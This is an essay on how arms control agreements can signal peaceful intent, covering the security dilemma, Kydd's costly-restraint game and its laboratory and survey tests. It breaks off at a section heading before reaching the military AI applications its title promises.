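# Arms control agreements as signals of intent: how restraint, the offense-defense balance and verification make them credible, with applications to military AI

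## Why states doubt each other's intentions, and what arms control might tell them

An arms control agreement is a commitment by two or more states to limit the weapons they hold, or how they deploy and use them. Some agreements cap numbers. Under the Washington naval agreements of 1922, for example, Japan accepted a fleet three-fifths the size of the American one. Others remove a type of weapon. In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 restricted deployment, allowing each superpower two bases for shooting down incoming missiles, and later only one. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 limits use. It forbids chemical warfare but leaves its members free to make and store chemical weapons.

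Agreements like these may also carry information about intentions. No government can directly observe whether another intends to attack. But a state planning an attack needs the means to carry it out and should be reluctant to give them up, so a rival's signature is some evidence that it has no such plan. The strength of that evidence depends on how much the limit would have hampered an aggressor, which political scientists have debated for decades.

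### The security dilemma

States doubt each other's intentions because no authority stands above them to enforce agreements or stop an attack, a condition that scholars of international relations call anarchy. Each state has to protect itself, and many of the steps it takes to do so make other states less safe, even when it wishes them no harm. Jervis (1978) described this problem, the security dilemma, in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the starting point for most later work.

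A navy built for defense can also threaten other states, unlike window bars, which protect a house without endangering the neighbors. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and a navy of that size could also raid coasts, cut off trade and isolate colonies. The Germans knew that in any quarrel Britain could threaten their colonies and trade. When Germany built a powerful fleet of its own, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, warned the king that if the German fleet ever became superior, the German army could conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory would bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis agreed that the German fleet was an anti-British instrument, but he thought the British often overlooked that their own navy was an instrument of coercion too, whether they intended it or not. Germany's fear does not excuse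 everything it did. In an article for GW Research (2011), a George Washington University magazine, the political scientist Charles Glaser counted the naval race among Germany's mistakes because it left Germany less secure than the alternatives would have.

States can fall into this trap even if they would all most prefer to have no arms. Jervis borrowed Rousseau's story of hunters who will all eat well if they trap a stag together, but who lose it if one of them runs off after a rabbit. In the arms version, each state likes mutual disarmament best, then being armed while the others are disarmed, then everyone being armed, and least of all being disarmed while the others are armed. A state that doubts the others will stay disarmed has reason to arm, to avoid that worst outcome.

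A British army memorandum of 1903, which Jervis quotes in a footnote, is a clear example of this reasoning. It compared three cases for railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan: Britain builds and Russia does not, Russia builds and Britain does not, or both build. It favored building, but it left out the fourth case, in which neither country built and both saved the money.

Governments make the problem worse when they assume that their own good intentions are obvious. In 1949 Secretary of State Dean Acheson told the Senate that the NATO treaty was aimed solely at armed aggression, and that any nation feeling threatened by it should remember the proverb about the guilty fleeing when no man pursues. On that reasoning, a frightened Soviet Union looks the same as a predatory one, since both would object. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara took a very different view in his 1967 speech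 "Mutual Deterrence", arguing that each superpower's nuclear build-up necessarily triggers a reaction on the other side, "Whatever be their intentions, whatever be our intentions" (quoted in Arms Control Wonk, 2014).

Sympathy for the other side's fears can also be dangerous. In the 1930s, partly because of what they believed about the causes of the First World War, British leaders thought Hitler had limited and legitimate grievances. Their policy would have suited a Germany that wanted only to be safe, but Jervis writes that it "helped destroy Europe".

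Better intelligence about weapons removes only part of the doubt. During the "missile gap" scare of the Eisenhower and Kennedy administrations, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in intercontinental missiles. The CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* traces the fear to reasonable but erroneous estimates of future Soviet strength. By September 1961 American analysts had positively identified Soviet missile complexes, and the *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961) rated its own figures as firmer than any before. The analysts could now count missiles with more confidence, but the count did not show what Soviet leaders meant to do with them.

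### Security-seeking and greedy states

The standard way to describe a rival's intentions comes from Glaser (1992), in *Political Consequences of Military Strategy*. A security-seeking state wants only to keep what it has and would not expand if it were safe, whereas a greedy state would. Glaser chose the word "greedy" because the usual labels, "expansionist" and "aggressor", don't distinguish states that take territory because they want it for its own sake from states that take it because they fear what will happen without it.

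So an attack does not prove greed. In one of Jervis's examples, the French government of 1799, the Directory, sought no new conquests. It attacked because it believed that only an offensive could split the coalition against it, though this defensive motive made no difference to France's neighbors.

In *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997), Glaser added that greedy states may also seek security. The earlier article had already criticized existing models for ignoring "insecure greedy states". Both traits come in degrees. Germany in 1914 is a plausible example of a state with both. Historians have long asked whether its leaders wanted to make it a world power or to prop up a weakening ally. Jervis thought the question partly misleading because the leaders believed that attacking was easier than defending, so war looked like the best way to do both.

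Greedy and insecure states call for opposite treatment. The standard prescription for a greedy state, as Glaser (2024) describes it in *Fear Factor*, is to deter it by building up military advantages and communicating resolve. The same measures make an insecure state more afraid. A rival that is both greedy and insecure needs to be deterred and reassured at once, and a measure that helps with one may undermine the other. During the Cold War, American hawks wanted more arms because they believed the Soviet Union was bent on expansion, while doves wanted restraint because they believed it was mostly reacting to American threats. Soviet weapons alone could hardly settle the argument, since either motive would explain them.

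### The offense-defense balance and distinguishability

The severity of the security dilemma depends on military facts as well as on motives. One such fact is the offense-defense balance, which is how easy it is to attack and take territory compared with defending it. Jervis broke the balance into two questions with different consequences.

One question is how much a state must spend on defense to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack. Suppose it takes 50 cents. If a state adds $100 million of such forces, its neighbor can offset them for $50 million. Even if the first state treats that whole sum as a new threat, it needs only $25 million to respond. The increases shrink each round, and the two states' combined added spending levels off near $200 million. If offsetting a dollar of offense instead takes $1.50, the successive responses are $150 million, $225 million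 and about $338 million, and they keep growing. These figures are invented, but they show why Jervis linked this question to arms races.

The other question is whether, with existing forces, it is better to strike first or to absorb the first blow. If striking first is better, a crisis is dangerous even between states that both want peace, because each has reason to move before the other does. In 1914 the great powers' armies believed that whoever moved first could disrupt the enemy's mobilization and gain an insurmountable lead. Their navies saw no such advantage. Submarines, mines and coastal fortifications made an attack on a fleet in harbor hopeless, so each navy prepared to defend itself at the start of the war. Leaders act on what they believe the balance to be, and they can misjudge it badly, as the armies did. Trenches and machine guns soon showed that they were wrong about the war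 on land.

Nuclear weapons are hard to classify as favoring offense or defense. No state can reliably block a large nuclear attack, but if it could still retaliate afterward, its rival has no reason to attack. Jervis treated this as equivalent to an advantage for the defense.

Distinguishability is a separate matter of whether observers can tell weapons and postures useful for attack from those useful only for defense. When they can, a state can make itself safer without frightening its neighbors, and they can learn something about its intentions from what it buys. Delegates to the disarmament conferences between the world wars spent much of their time on this distinction and got stuck. The Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga maintained that a weapon is offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at". The British foreign secretary, Sir John Simon, replied that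 practical people could still recognize many clear cases of each, even without a precise dividing line.

Simon's argument was slightly stronger. A fortress cannot be moved into another country, while heavy mobile guns are especially good at destroying fortresses, and most of the delegations agreed that such guns were particularly valuable to a state planning an attack. But whether a weapon serves attack or defense often depends on circumstances. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without anti-aircraft weapons to cover the battlefield, even though these weapons seem purely defensive because they must wait for enemy planes to come to them. Aggressors also build forts, as Hitler did. With nuclear weapons, protecting one's own cities threatens the other side, because a state that no longer fears retaliation is freer to attack. McNamara tried to explain this over lunch at the Glassboro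 summit in June 1967 to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, whom the National Security Archive (2021) describes as bemused.

Buying offensive weapons is therefore imperfect evidence that a state is greedy. Jervis noted that a peaceful state might want them because defense costs too much, because it may have to retake territory lost in the opening weeks of a war, or because it has promised to help an ally by attacking.

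Some scholars doubt that the offense-defense balance makes much difference. Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, finds that great powers always face the dilemma and that it nearly always drives them to compete. Glaser, by contrast, has argued that the Pacific Ocean and nuclear deterrence leave the United States and China room to avoid the worst of it. If Rosato is right, even peaceful great powers will rarely risk accepting arms limits that seriously constrain them, so their rivals will seldom be able to learn their intentions from a treaty.

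### What governments want from arms control

Governments negotiate arms limits for several reasons, most of which have little to do with revealing intentions. One is to save money. In the mid-1960s, President Lyndon Johnson was paying for the Vietnam War and a large domestic program, and did not want an expensive race in missile defenses as well. Another is stability, which governments seek by limiting the weapons that reward whoever strikes first. A state may also hope that the limits will hold back its rival more than itself. *The Purposes of Arms Control*, a history of these motives, adds that disarmament advocates hope treaties will weaken the interest groups that push for war.

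The ABM Treaty shows how mixed the motives for arms control can be. Officials in the State Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency thought missile defenses were destabilizing and wanted as few as possible. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird and his deputy, David Packard, thought the United States had technical superiority in missile defense. Laird and Packard accepted strict limits in 1969 because Congress seemed unwilling to pay for more than two sites, and a treaty would hold the Soviets to the same number. When senators later seemed more willing to pay, the Defense Department began pressing for a ratio of four American bases to one Soviet base. The treaty that Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed allowed each side two. Moscow could not have learned from these equal limits which American faction it was dealing with. *The Purposes of Arms Control* therefore warns against treating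 negotiations as proof that states are becoming more cooperative.

Another purpose of arms control is to give states information about each other's intentions. Whether a treaty does this does not depend on why a government says it signed. Accepting a treaty purely to save money can still reveal a state's intentions if a greedy state would have turned the treaty down. But if a greedy state would have signed just as readily, signing reveals nothing, even when it is meant as a gesture of goodwill.

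### Signals, and how an observer learns from them

A signal is something a state does in view of others that can change their beliefs about what kind of state it is. Declarations of peaceful intent are weak signals because peaceful and aggressive states alike can make them while giving up almost nothing. In January 1939 Mussolini told the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, that Hitler was arming for defensive reasons. Chamberlain replied that German forces were already too strong for any combination of powers to attack successfully, and asked what Germany could want with more. Mussolini's assurance counted for little against the evidence of those forces, since he would have given it whether or not it was true.

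Acts of restraint can be better evidence of a state's intentions, but *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma* points out that to demonstrate its motives, a security-seeking state must often make itself more vulnerable to potential aggressors. Game theorists have built formal models of when that risk is worth taking. Working out what an observer should infer from restraint takes only some arithmetic.

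Call the observer's trust *t*: the probability it assigns to the other state being security-seeking. Say that *t* starts at 1/3. The observer proposes a limit on weapons, and believes that 90 percent of security-seeking states would accept it but only 30 percent of greedy ones. The other state accepts. Imagine 300 states like this one, of which 100 are security-seeking and 200 are greedy. Ninety of the first group accept, and so do 60 of the second. That makes 150 acceptances, 90 of them from security-seeking states, and trust rises to 90/150, or 60 percent. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answer:

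new trust = 0.9*t* / (0.9*t* + 0.3(1 − *t*))

A refusal carries information as well. Ten security-seeking states and 140 greedy ones would refuse, so trust after a refusal falls to 10/150, or about 7 percent. The starting point matters a good deal too, as the same offer shows for a hawk, the observer above and a dove:

| Trust before the offer | Trust if the other state accepts | Trust if it refuses |
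|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 2% |
| 33% | 60% | 7% |
| 67% | 86% | 22% |

A hawk and a dove can thus see a state sign an agreement, agree on how much that proves about its intentions, and still disagree about whether the state is safe to deal with. Their estimates also cover only its present intentions. Jervis stressed that leaders cannot bind their successors, so a state that is security-seeking today may have other aims in ten years.

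The observer supplies the starting level of trust. The 90 and 30 percent figures have to come from a judgment about how much each type of state would lose by accepting the limit. If the proposal had covered only weapons that nobody wanted, 90 percent of both types might have accepted, and trust would have stayed at one third. Acceptance would have raised trust to about 94 percent if greedy states had so much to lose that only 3 percent of them would sign, while the other type's rate stayed at 90 percent.

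## How costly restraint separates peaceful from aggressive states

To work out when each type of state would hold back, Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, used a game in which two states meet twice. Kydd developed the game further in a 2005 book, *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*, and most later work on reassurance builds on it. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, restated the game with simple payoffs and paid people to play it in a laboratory.

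### Two states that meet twice

For example, two neighbors might have tanks all along their shared border. They would first decide whether to pull back from one province, and later whether to pull back from the rest. In each round, both states choose at the same time whether to show restraint or arm, and each sees the other's choice before the next round. Each state knows its own motives but has only its trust, *t*, to judge the other's by, and *t* is the same for both states in the model.

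These are the payoffs that Yoder and Haynes use for the second round:

| What happens | Security-seeking state gets | Greedy state gets |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain themselves | 2 | 1 |
| It arms while the other holds back | 1 | 2 |
| Both arm | 0 | 0 |
| It holds back while the other arms | −1 | −1 |

The columns differ only in the top two rows. A security-seeking state most prefers mutual restraint, just as Rousseau's hunters preferred the stag. A greedy state most prefers to arm while its neighbor holds back. Its payoffs match the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the other, no matter what the other does. Both types lose the same amount if they hold back and the other side arms, because a greedy state values its own security too.

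If the two states met only once, restraint would make sense only if trust were fairly high. Compared with arming, a security-seeking state that holds back gains 1 if the other side also holds back (2 instead of 1) and loses 1 if the other side arms (−1 instead of 0). Restraint is therefore worthwhile only if the other side is at least as likely to hold back as to arm. A greedy state always arms in a single meeting, so the chance that the other side holds back is at most *t*. If trust is below 50 percent, two security-seeking states will arm against each other even though both would prefer mutual restraint.

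A second round changes this, because a state's action in the first can affect how the other state treats it in the second. Kydd multiplied all the first-round payoffs by a number, α, which represents the stakes of the first round relative to the second. If the province is worth a quarter as much as the rest of the border, α is 0.25. If α is 2, the states risk twice as much in their first act of restraint as they will later.

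### The range of stakes that separates the two types

Ideally, every security-seeking state holds back in the first round and every greedy state arms, so each state learns which type the other is. Game theorists call this separation. Suppose states expect this and therefore hold back in the second round only if both sides held back in the first. Separation can last only if neither type would do better by behaving like the other.

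A greedy state might pose as a peaceful one. In the first round the pose costs it α, whatever the other side does. If the other side holds back, the greedy state settles for α when it could have had 2α, and if the other side arms, it gets −α when it could have had 0. Its reward comes in the second round. With probability *t* the other state is security-seeking, has been fooled, and holds back while the greedy state arms and collects 2. The expected reward is therefore 2*t*, and a greedy state will drop the pose and arm at once if

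α ≥ 2*t*

A security-seeking state has to decide whether it dares to hold back. In the first round, restraint gains it α if the other side turns out to be security-seeking too, and costs it α if the other side is greedy. On average that is a loss of α(1 − 2*t*). Its reward in the second round is a probability *t* of mutual restraint, worth 2. So it will take the risk if

α(1 − 2*t*) ≤ 2*t*

Both types have the same expected reward, 2*t*, but the greedy state gives up α for it and the security-seeking state gives up only α(1 − 2*t*). As long as trust is above zero, the security-seeking state gives up less, so some level of stakes always exists at which restraint is worthwhile for a security-seeking state but not for a greedy one. Kydd's general result is that reassurance can work if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

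With trust at one third, the stakes that separate the two types run from 0.67 to 2. At 10 percent they run only from 0.20 to 0.25. The same two conditions give the range for any other level of trust:

| Trust (*t*) | Lowest α that separates | Highest α that separates |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | no limit |
| 40% | 0.80 | 4.00 |
| 33% | 0.67 | 2.00 |
| 20% | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 10% | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 5% | 0.10 | 0.11 |
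| 1% | 0.0200 | 0.0204 |

Kydd concluded in the 2005 book that security-seeking states can cooperate "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with". The table supports this. The more states distrust each other, the smaller their first step has to be, but there is always a range of sizes that works.

The table also shows how hard it would be to set the right stakes. When trust is one third, a negotiator could set them at 0.8 or 1.8 and still tell security-seeking states from greedy ones. When trust is 10 percent, there is almost no margin for error. A negotiator who overestimated it at 15 percent would set the stakes between 0.30 and 0.43, and even security-seeking states would refuse. One who underestimated it at 5 percent would set them near 0.1, low enough for greedy states to join. No government knows its rival's trust to within five percentage points, and negotiators cannot set an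 agreement's stakes at any level they choose.

### Stakes that are too low or too high

When the stakes are too low, greedy states gain by posing as peaceful. If trust is one third and α is 0.4, a greedy state that arms at once can expect a payoff of 0.27 over the two rounds. If it poses as peaceful first and arms later, it can expect 0.53, as long as the other side believes the pose.

But if every greedy state posed as peaceful, restraint would be no evidence of a state's intentions, and trust would stay at one third, too low for anyone to hold back in the second round. Greedy states would then gain nothing by posing. In the model's equilibrium, greedy states pose some of the time, and security-seeking states respond to restraint with restraint some of the time. Occasionally, a greedy state catches a peaceful one off guard when the stakes are high.

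Low stakes are more dangerous between states that already trust each other fairly well. When trust *t* is at least one half and the stakes α are below 2*t*, every state holds back in the first round, which game theorists call pooling. This restraint reveals nothing about motives, but security-seeking states already trust enough to hold back again in the second round, while greedy states arm. At 60 percent trust, a security-seeking state that has completed a smooth first agreement still has a 40 percent chance of being exploited in the next one. Greedy states also gain more from posing as security-seeking when trust is higher, so the lowest stakes that separate the two types rise with trust.

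When stakes are above the range, states also pool, but by all arming. If trust is one third and α is 3, a security-seeking state expects 0.67 from restraint and 1.00 from arming while the other side holds back. It therefore arms, as do all other security-seeking states, and they all arm again in the second round. Two peaceful states can go through both rounds without learning anything about each other.

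### Why the pessimists are unconvinced

Offensive realists, who hold that states can never be confident of each other's intentions and must therefore compete for power, had long expected signals of restraint to fail. They argue that restraint is too dangerous even for peaceful states when they are insecure, but that when states are safe enough to risk it, greedy ones will show restraint too and wait for a better moment to expand. They call this a Goldilocks problem because credible restraint would need conditions in between, which they think rarely if ever occur.

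Kydd's model includes both dangers and still finds a range of stakes between them. Yoder and Haynes therefore call offensive realism incoherent as a theory of rational states. A rational state cannot assume the worst about a rival that has just done something a greedy state would have lost too much by doing. But the model shows only that a suitable level of stakes exists. An offensive realist could accept the algebra and still expect governments to fail to find that level, agree on it and build a treaty around it.

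The game also has an outcome in which every state arms in both rounds because it expects every other state to do so no matter what. No state then has a reason to hold back, whatever the level of trust or the stakes. Kydd, Yoder and Haynes all ignore this outcome because security-seeking states with enough trust would be unlikely to settle on arming when restraint would leave both better off. That seems reasonable for states already on decent terms, but it is less persuasive for two rivals that have been arming against each other for decades and expect to continue.

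Yoder has since argued, in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (2026), that models like this one make reassurance look easier than it is. A state that is willing to fight can often prove it without giving up much, for instance by staking its reputation on a threat it fully intends to carry out. Peaceful states rarely have such an easy way to prove their intentions. Some will therefore not signal at all, and greedy states can then hide among them, because failing to signal no longer proves greed.

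Yoder adds that an observer often cannot tell which issue a signal is about. The United States, for example, bargains hard with China over Taiwan but is unsure whether China means to uphold or challenge the rules of the world economy. A Chinese concession on one issue may reveal little about the other, and a greedy state has a strong incentive to claim that its restraint concerns whatever its rival cares about most. Kydd's game does not address this problem because its two states have only one dispute. It also holds the payoffs fixed, although they vary with military technology, and leaves out shifts in power and changes of mind between rounds.

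The players in Kydd's game also see exactly what the other side did, but real governments often don't. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky 2023) separates uncertainty about what an adversary wants from uncertainty about what it has done. A state that pulls its tanks back from the province gains nothing if its neighbor's intelligence service reports that they are still there.

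### What happened when people played the game

Yoder and Haynes tested the model at an experimental economics laboratory at Purdue University. They ran 18 sessions with 321 subjects, nearly all undergraduates, who played the game 24 to 43 times per session. This gave 8,046 observations.

In each game, the computer paired two players at random and gave each either the security-seeking or the greedy payoffs, rescaled so that the second round paid $1, $0.67, $0.33 or nothing. Players knew their own type but only the probability that the other player was security-seeking, which was one in three, one in two or two in three. The first-round stakes also varied, with α set at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 or 2. After the first round, players saw what the other had done, guessed the other's type for a 50-cent prize, and rated their confidence in the guess numerically. Then they played the second round.

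Yoder and Haynes chose conditions that favored the model. An earlier trial that used only the lowest level of trust had produced far less restraint than they expected, so they added two higher levels. The three levels of trust and six levels of stakes make 18 combinations. In 17 of them, the model predicts that security-seeking players will hold back in the first round, and in 14 it predicts that every pair of these players will end up in mutual restraint. If the model failed under these conditions, it would be unlikely to do better with real governments.

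The players' behavior followed the pattern Kydd described. As the stakes (α) rose from 0.2 to 0.4, greedy players became much less willing to hold back in the first round. Security-seeking players held back about as often at 0.6 as at 0.2 and became less willing only above 0.6. Restraint was therefore better evidence that a player was security-seeking when the stakes were higher. Security-seeking players accounted for less than 60 percent of first-round acts of restraint at α = 0.2 and nearly 85 percent at α = 2. If the three levels of trust came up about equally often, half of all players were security-seeking, so restraint at the lowest stakes was only weak evidence of a player's type.

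When a player gave up more by showing restraint in the first round, the other player became more confident that they were security-seeking and more willing to hold back in the second round. Pairs of security-seeking players did best at intermediate stakes and worst at the lowest and highest stakes, as Kydd's argument implies.

But they did much worse than the model predicts. Across all levels of trust, the rate of mutual restraint in the second round was highest at α = 0.6, where just over 40 percent of security-seeking pairs achieved it. Even at the highest level of trust, the rate peaked at 54 percent, when α was 1. In that case, the model predicts that security-seeking players will show restraint in the second round because of their initial trust alone, without learning anything from the first.

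Low trust hurt cooperation more than Kydd's conclusion would suggest. When players had a one-in-three chance of facing a security seeker, pairs of security seekers ended in conflict 60 to 80 percent of the time at stakes between 0.4 and 1. Yet at stakes of 0.8 and 1, the model predicts that the two types will separate completely and every such pair will succeed. The high conflict rate counts against the claim that initial distrust is no real obstacle, but Yoder and Haynes note that it does not refute the model's logic, because Kydd's own algebra makes the workable range of stakes shrink as trust falls.

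### Players who assumed the worst

Much of the shortfall came from security-seeking players who armed when they would have earned more by holding back. Yoder and Haynes calculated when restraint would earn more, given how people in the laboratory actually behaved, including their mistakes. In those situations, security-seeking players armed 43.4 percent of the time. With high trust and α at 0.6, for example, a player could expect $0.91 from holding back in the first round and $0.65 from arming.

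Some players who armed may simply have disliked risk, but their beliefs also differed from those of players who held back. When players who had armed saw that the other side had held back, they raised their trust by about 19 percentage points on average, while players who had held back themselves raised theirs by about 25 points. Given the same evidence, players who had armed guessed the other player's type correctly 65 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for those who had held back.

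Kydd was right that costly restraint separates peaceful from aggressive types and that people learn from it. His critics were also right that peaceful players would often fail to find each other, especially when they started out suspicious. Only some players in the laboratory assumed the worst, although all faced the same incentives, which is evidence against the offensive realist claim that anarchy forces all states to do so. Yoder and Haynes conclude that worst-case thinking is a trait of particular decision-makers, and they point to the first Trump administration, which expressed great confidence that China was hostile while experts were still divided.

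If this is right, the effect of an offer of restraint depends partly on who is in office on the other side. The pessimism of a few players also makes arming sensible for the rest, because a peaceful player has less reason to hold back when it knows that many others will arm regardless.

### How far students can stand for governments

The subjects were undergraduates playing for a dollar, so their behavior may not tell us much about foreign ministers. Yoder and Haynes cite earlier research in which students differed from military officers in how they gathered information, handled uncertainty and made decisions. They argue that if students reason less carefully than officials, they should stray further from the model's predictions, so it is reassuring that even students responded to the stakes in the predicted direction. They add that most of their subjects were majors in a well-regarded economics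 program and were likely to understand the incentives.

That argument supports the direction of the effects much better than their size. Officials may be more rational than students, so peaceful governments could identify each other more often than the 40 or 50 percent of pairs that did so at Purdue. Yoder and Haynes grant this, but they think the burden of proof now falls on the optimists.

There are also reasons to expect governments to do worse. The players knew the exact odds that their partner was security-seeking and the exact payoffs of both types, and they saw each other's moves without error. Governments have to guess at all of these. A player who was exploited lost less than a dollar and met someone new in the next game, while a state that misjudges a rival may not get another chance. The players did face one difficulty that negotiators don't, because they could not talk to each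 other. This probably doesn't matter much, since aggressive states can make the same promises as peaceful ones, but negotiators do spend a good part of their time explaining what a concession is supposed to mean. The Purdue percentages are best treated as a rough sign that the model is too optimistic, rather than as estimates of how often real states succeed.

### Whether people believe assurances from real countries

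The subjects at Purdue judged anonymous strangers, whereas survey experiments ask people about countries they already have opinions on, and those opinions interfere with how they judge signals. *The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2019) reports two survey experiments on how Americans interpreted signals surrounding the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. The people who had needed reassurance least were the most likely to change their minds, so costly signals pushed opinions further apart.

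This is a problem for the usual models of trust, which assume that hawks and doves interpret the same evidence in the same way. If hawks discount evidence of restraint, then restraint is least persuasive to the people a peaceful state most needs to convince. The Purdue experiment fits this pattern, since more suspicious players learned less from the same signal even though the game didn't involve national loyalties.

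A record of past restraint may help make a state's promises believable. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro study threats in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*. A threat works only if it comes with a believable promise not to punish a target that complies. "One more step and I shoot" gives a person no reason to stop unless they believe stopping will keep them from being shot. The same goes for a country facing a demand from a stronger one. Saddam Hussein had little reason to comply with American demands in 2002 and 2003 if he thought Washington would remove him anyway.

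A survey experiment in March 2018 presented a fictional crisis to a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans. In the scenario, set in 2025, China demands that the United States recognize its sovereignty over the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus. China promises peaceful relations if the United States agrees and threatens to put pressure on American forces if it doesn't. Some respondents read that China had the stronger military in the region, others that the United States did. All read that China had settled a similar dispute with Vietnam in 2020. Half were told that China had kept to that deal, and half that it had since pressed Vietnam for more.

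Respondents then judged how likely China was to go on challenging the American military presence even if it got the islands. Reading that China had kept its deal with Vietnam raised their average trust in its assurance from 1.72 (mild doubt) to 2.06 (roughly even odds) on a scale from 0 to 4. The effect was modest, and China's record explained only about 2 percent of the variation in answers, but a good record still made respondents about 13 percent less willing to resist China's demand.

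Military superiority lowered the credibility of China's assurances by about 0.2 points and raised the credibility of its threats by about 0.4. The record of restraint had no detectable effect on how seriously people took the threats. A strong state therefore needs a reputation for restraint more than a weak one does, and may be able to build one without weakening its threats. Cebul and his coauthors give Bismarck as an example. After defeating Austria he took none of its territory, and he then tied Germany into a series of treaties. They argue that this calmed Germany's neighbors and helped delay an alliance between France and Russia. In Kydd's terms, Bismarck gave up an easy gain that a greedier leader would have found hard to forgo.

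In that study, the China that broke its deal with Vietnam was also the more aggressive China, so respondents may have been reacting to the pressure on Vietnam and cared little about the broken agreement. Takei (2025), in *International Reputation Costs and Assurances*, set out to isolate the effect of the broken promise. In May 2024, 1,515 American adults read that either China or Japan had announced a massive military buildup at some point in the 2030s. The buildup was the same in every version, but half of the respondents also read that it departed from the country's earlier commitment, to a "peaceful rise" for China or to military restraint for Japan.

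All of them then rated how likely they would be to believe that country's future commitments. For China, mention of the broken commitment lowered the average answer by 0.40 on a four-point scale, and the share of people likely to believe China fell by 18 percentage points. For Japan, the average fell by 0.16, from 3.07 to 2.91, and the share likely to believe Japan fell by 5 points, a drop small enough that it could be due to chance. Takei's explanation is that people blame a rival's bad behavior on its character but an ally's on its circumstances, and that Americans may even welcome a Japanese buildup.

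These results matter for a type of signal that Kydd's game leaves out. A state that holds back in the first round takes its risk right away, whereas a state that ties its hands with a public promise loses reputation only if it breaks its word. Promises would therefore be an attractive way for a peaceful state to reassure others if the penalty for breaking them were large enough. In the payoffs above, a greedy state facing a neighbor that holds back gains 2 by arming and 1 by also holding back. A penalty of less than 1 would not stop it from promising peace and then arming. A larger penalty would make it keep its promise, but its neighbor still would not know what it wanted.

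Takei's experiment shows that the penalty exists, at least in the view of the American public, and that it is heavier for a rival. It cannot show whether the penalty is large compared with what a state might gain from war. Takei also did not test whether people believe a promise more because breaking it would bring a penalty, which the article leaves open. Evidence is mixed on whether citizens punish their own leader for breaking a promise of peace. Two earlier experiments found that they do, but Takei and a colleague could not reproduce the result of one of them.

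The respondents in both surveys were ordinary citizens, who do not negotiate treaties. Cebul and his coauthors repeated their analysis on the respondents who most resembled policymakers and got similar results. They also argue that officials, who are more used to thinking several moves ahead, should if anything pay more attention to whether a promise will hold. That is plausible, but officials also weigh other things, including intelligence reports and allies' views.

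Takei also measured the damage by asking whether people supported the change of policy, trusted the country's government and its citizens, and wanted to work with its government. Only three of the eight comparisons showed a clear effect, and China suffered no more damage than Japan on any of these measures. People who had just read about a broken promise were not clearly less willing to work with the government that broke it. If governments are as forgiving, a greedy state can promise peace, break its word and still expect to find partners, so its rivals have less reason to take the promise seriously.

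## How the offense-defense balance changes what a limit reveals

In Kydd's game, a state that holds back while its rival arms always loses the same amount, but in reality the loss depends on geography and weapons. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could be relaxed about trouble on the European continent because it would still have time to stop an aggressor after its intentions became clear. Austria, surrounded by strong powers, would already be in grave danger by then. Jervis used this contrast to explain why Austria claimed a right to interfere in its neighbors' affairs and Britain rejected the idea.

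When weapons favor the attacker, a greedy state gives up more by accepting a limit, so signing is stronger evidence of peaceful intent. But a greedy state also gains more by cheating a neighbor that trusts it, so a peaceful state takes a bigger risk by accepting the limit.

### Four combinations of balance and distinguishability

Jervis combined the offense-defense balance with distinguishability to get four situations:

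| Situation | A security-seeking state builds | A greedy state builds | An observer learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offense has the advantage, weapons look alike | Forces that can attack | The same forces | Almost nothing |
| Defense has the advantage, weapons look alike | A moderate number of general-purpose forces | More of the same forces | Something from the amount, little from the type |
| Offense has the advantage, weapons differ | Defensive weapons if it can afford enough, otherwise offensive ones | Offensive weapons | That a buyer of defenses is probably peaceful, but not that a buyer of offense is greedy |
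| Defense has the advantage, weapons differ | Defensive weapons | Offensive weapons, with some defenses | A good deal, in Jervis's view |

Peaceful states fare worst when attack has the advantage and offensive weapons can't be distinguished from defensive ones. They need the same forces as an aggressor and have the same reason to use them first. A proposal to limit those forces reveals little about intent, because peaceful and aggressive states both have strong reasons to refuse it. Jervis thought Europe before the First World War came closest to this situation, but conceded that no case fits it completely and that the theory cannot easily explain how the great powers avoided war in several earlier crises.

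According to Jervis, defense has had the advantage in most periods of history, but offensive and defensive weapons have been hard to tell apart. Fortifications make attack difficult, but the armies and mobile guns that support them can also support an invasion. An observer can therefore learn little from the type of weapon a state has, and the amount matters more. A state that keeps fewer arms than its rival shows that it currently lacks the means or the wish to expand. A heavily armed state, however, may be greedy or may only fear attack.

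When offensive and defensive weapons can be told apart but attack has the advantage, a peaceful state can reassure its neighbors by buying only defenses, as long as it can afford enough of them. Jervis imagined both superpowers relying on missile submarines and each becoming very good at hunting the other's. A peaceful superpower could then show restraint by not threatening its rival's submarines. Jervis doubted that such restraint would last, because leaders would want more protection than the enemy's fear of retaliation provides, and because leaders who know they would never exploit their own safety tend to assume that the other side knows it too.

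Jervis called the combination of a defense advantage and distinguishable weapons "doubly stable". Peaceful states have no reason to buy offensive forces, so a state that buys them reveals its aggressive intent. In Jervis's judgment, this world would have existed in the first decade of the twentieth century if governments had understood their own weapons. Europe at that time is therefore an example of the worst combination in terms of what leaders believed, and of the best in terms of what their weapons could do. Even a purely peaceful Germany would have bought offensive forces if it overestimated the advantage of attacking, so its neighbors could not have reliably inferred its intent from the purchase.

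### The dispute between Glaser and Montgomery

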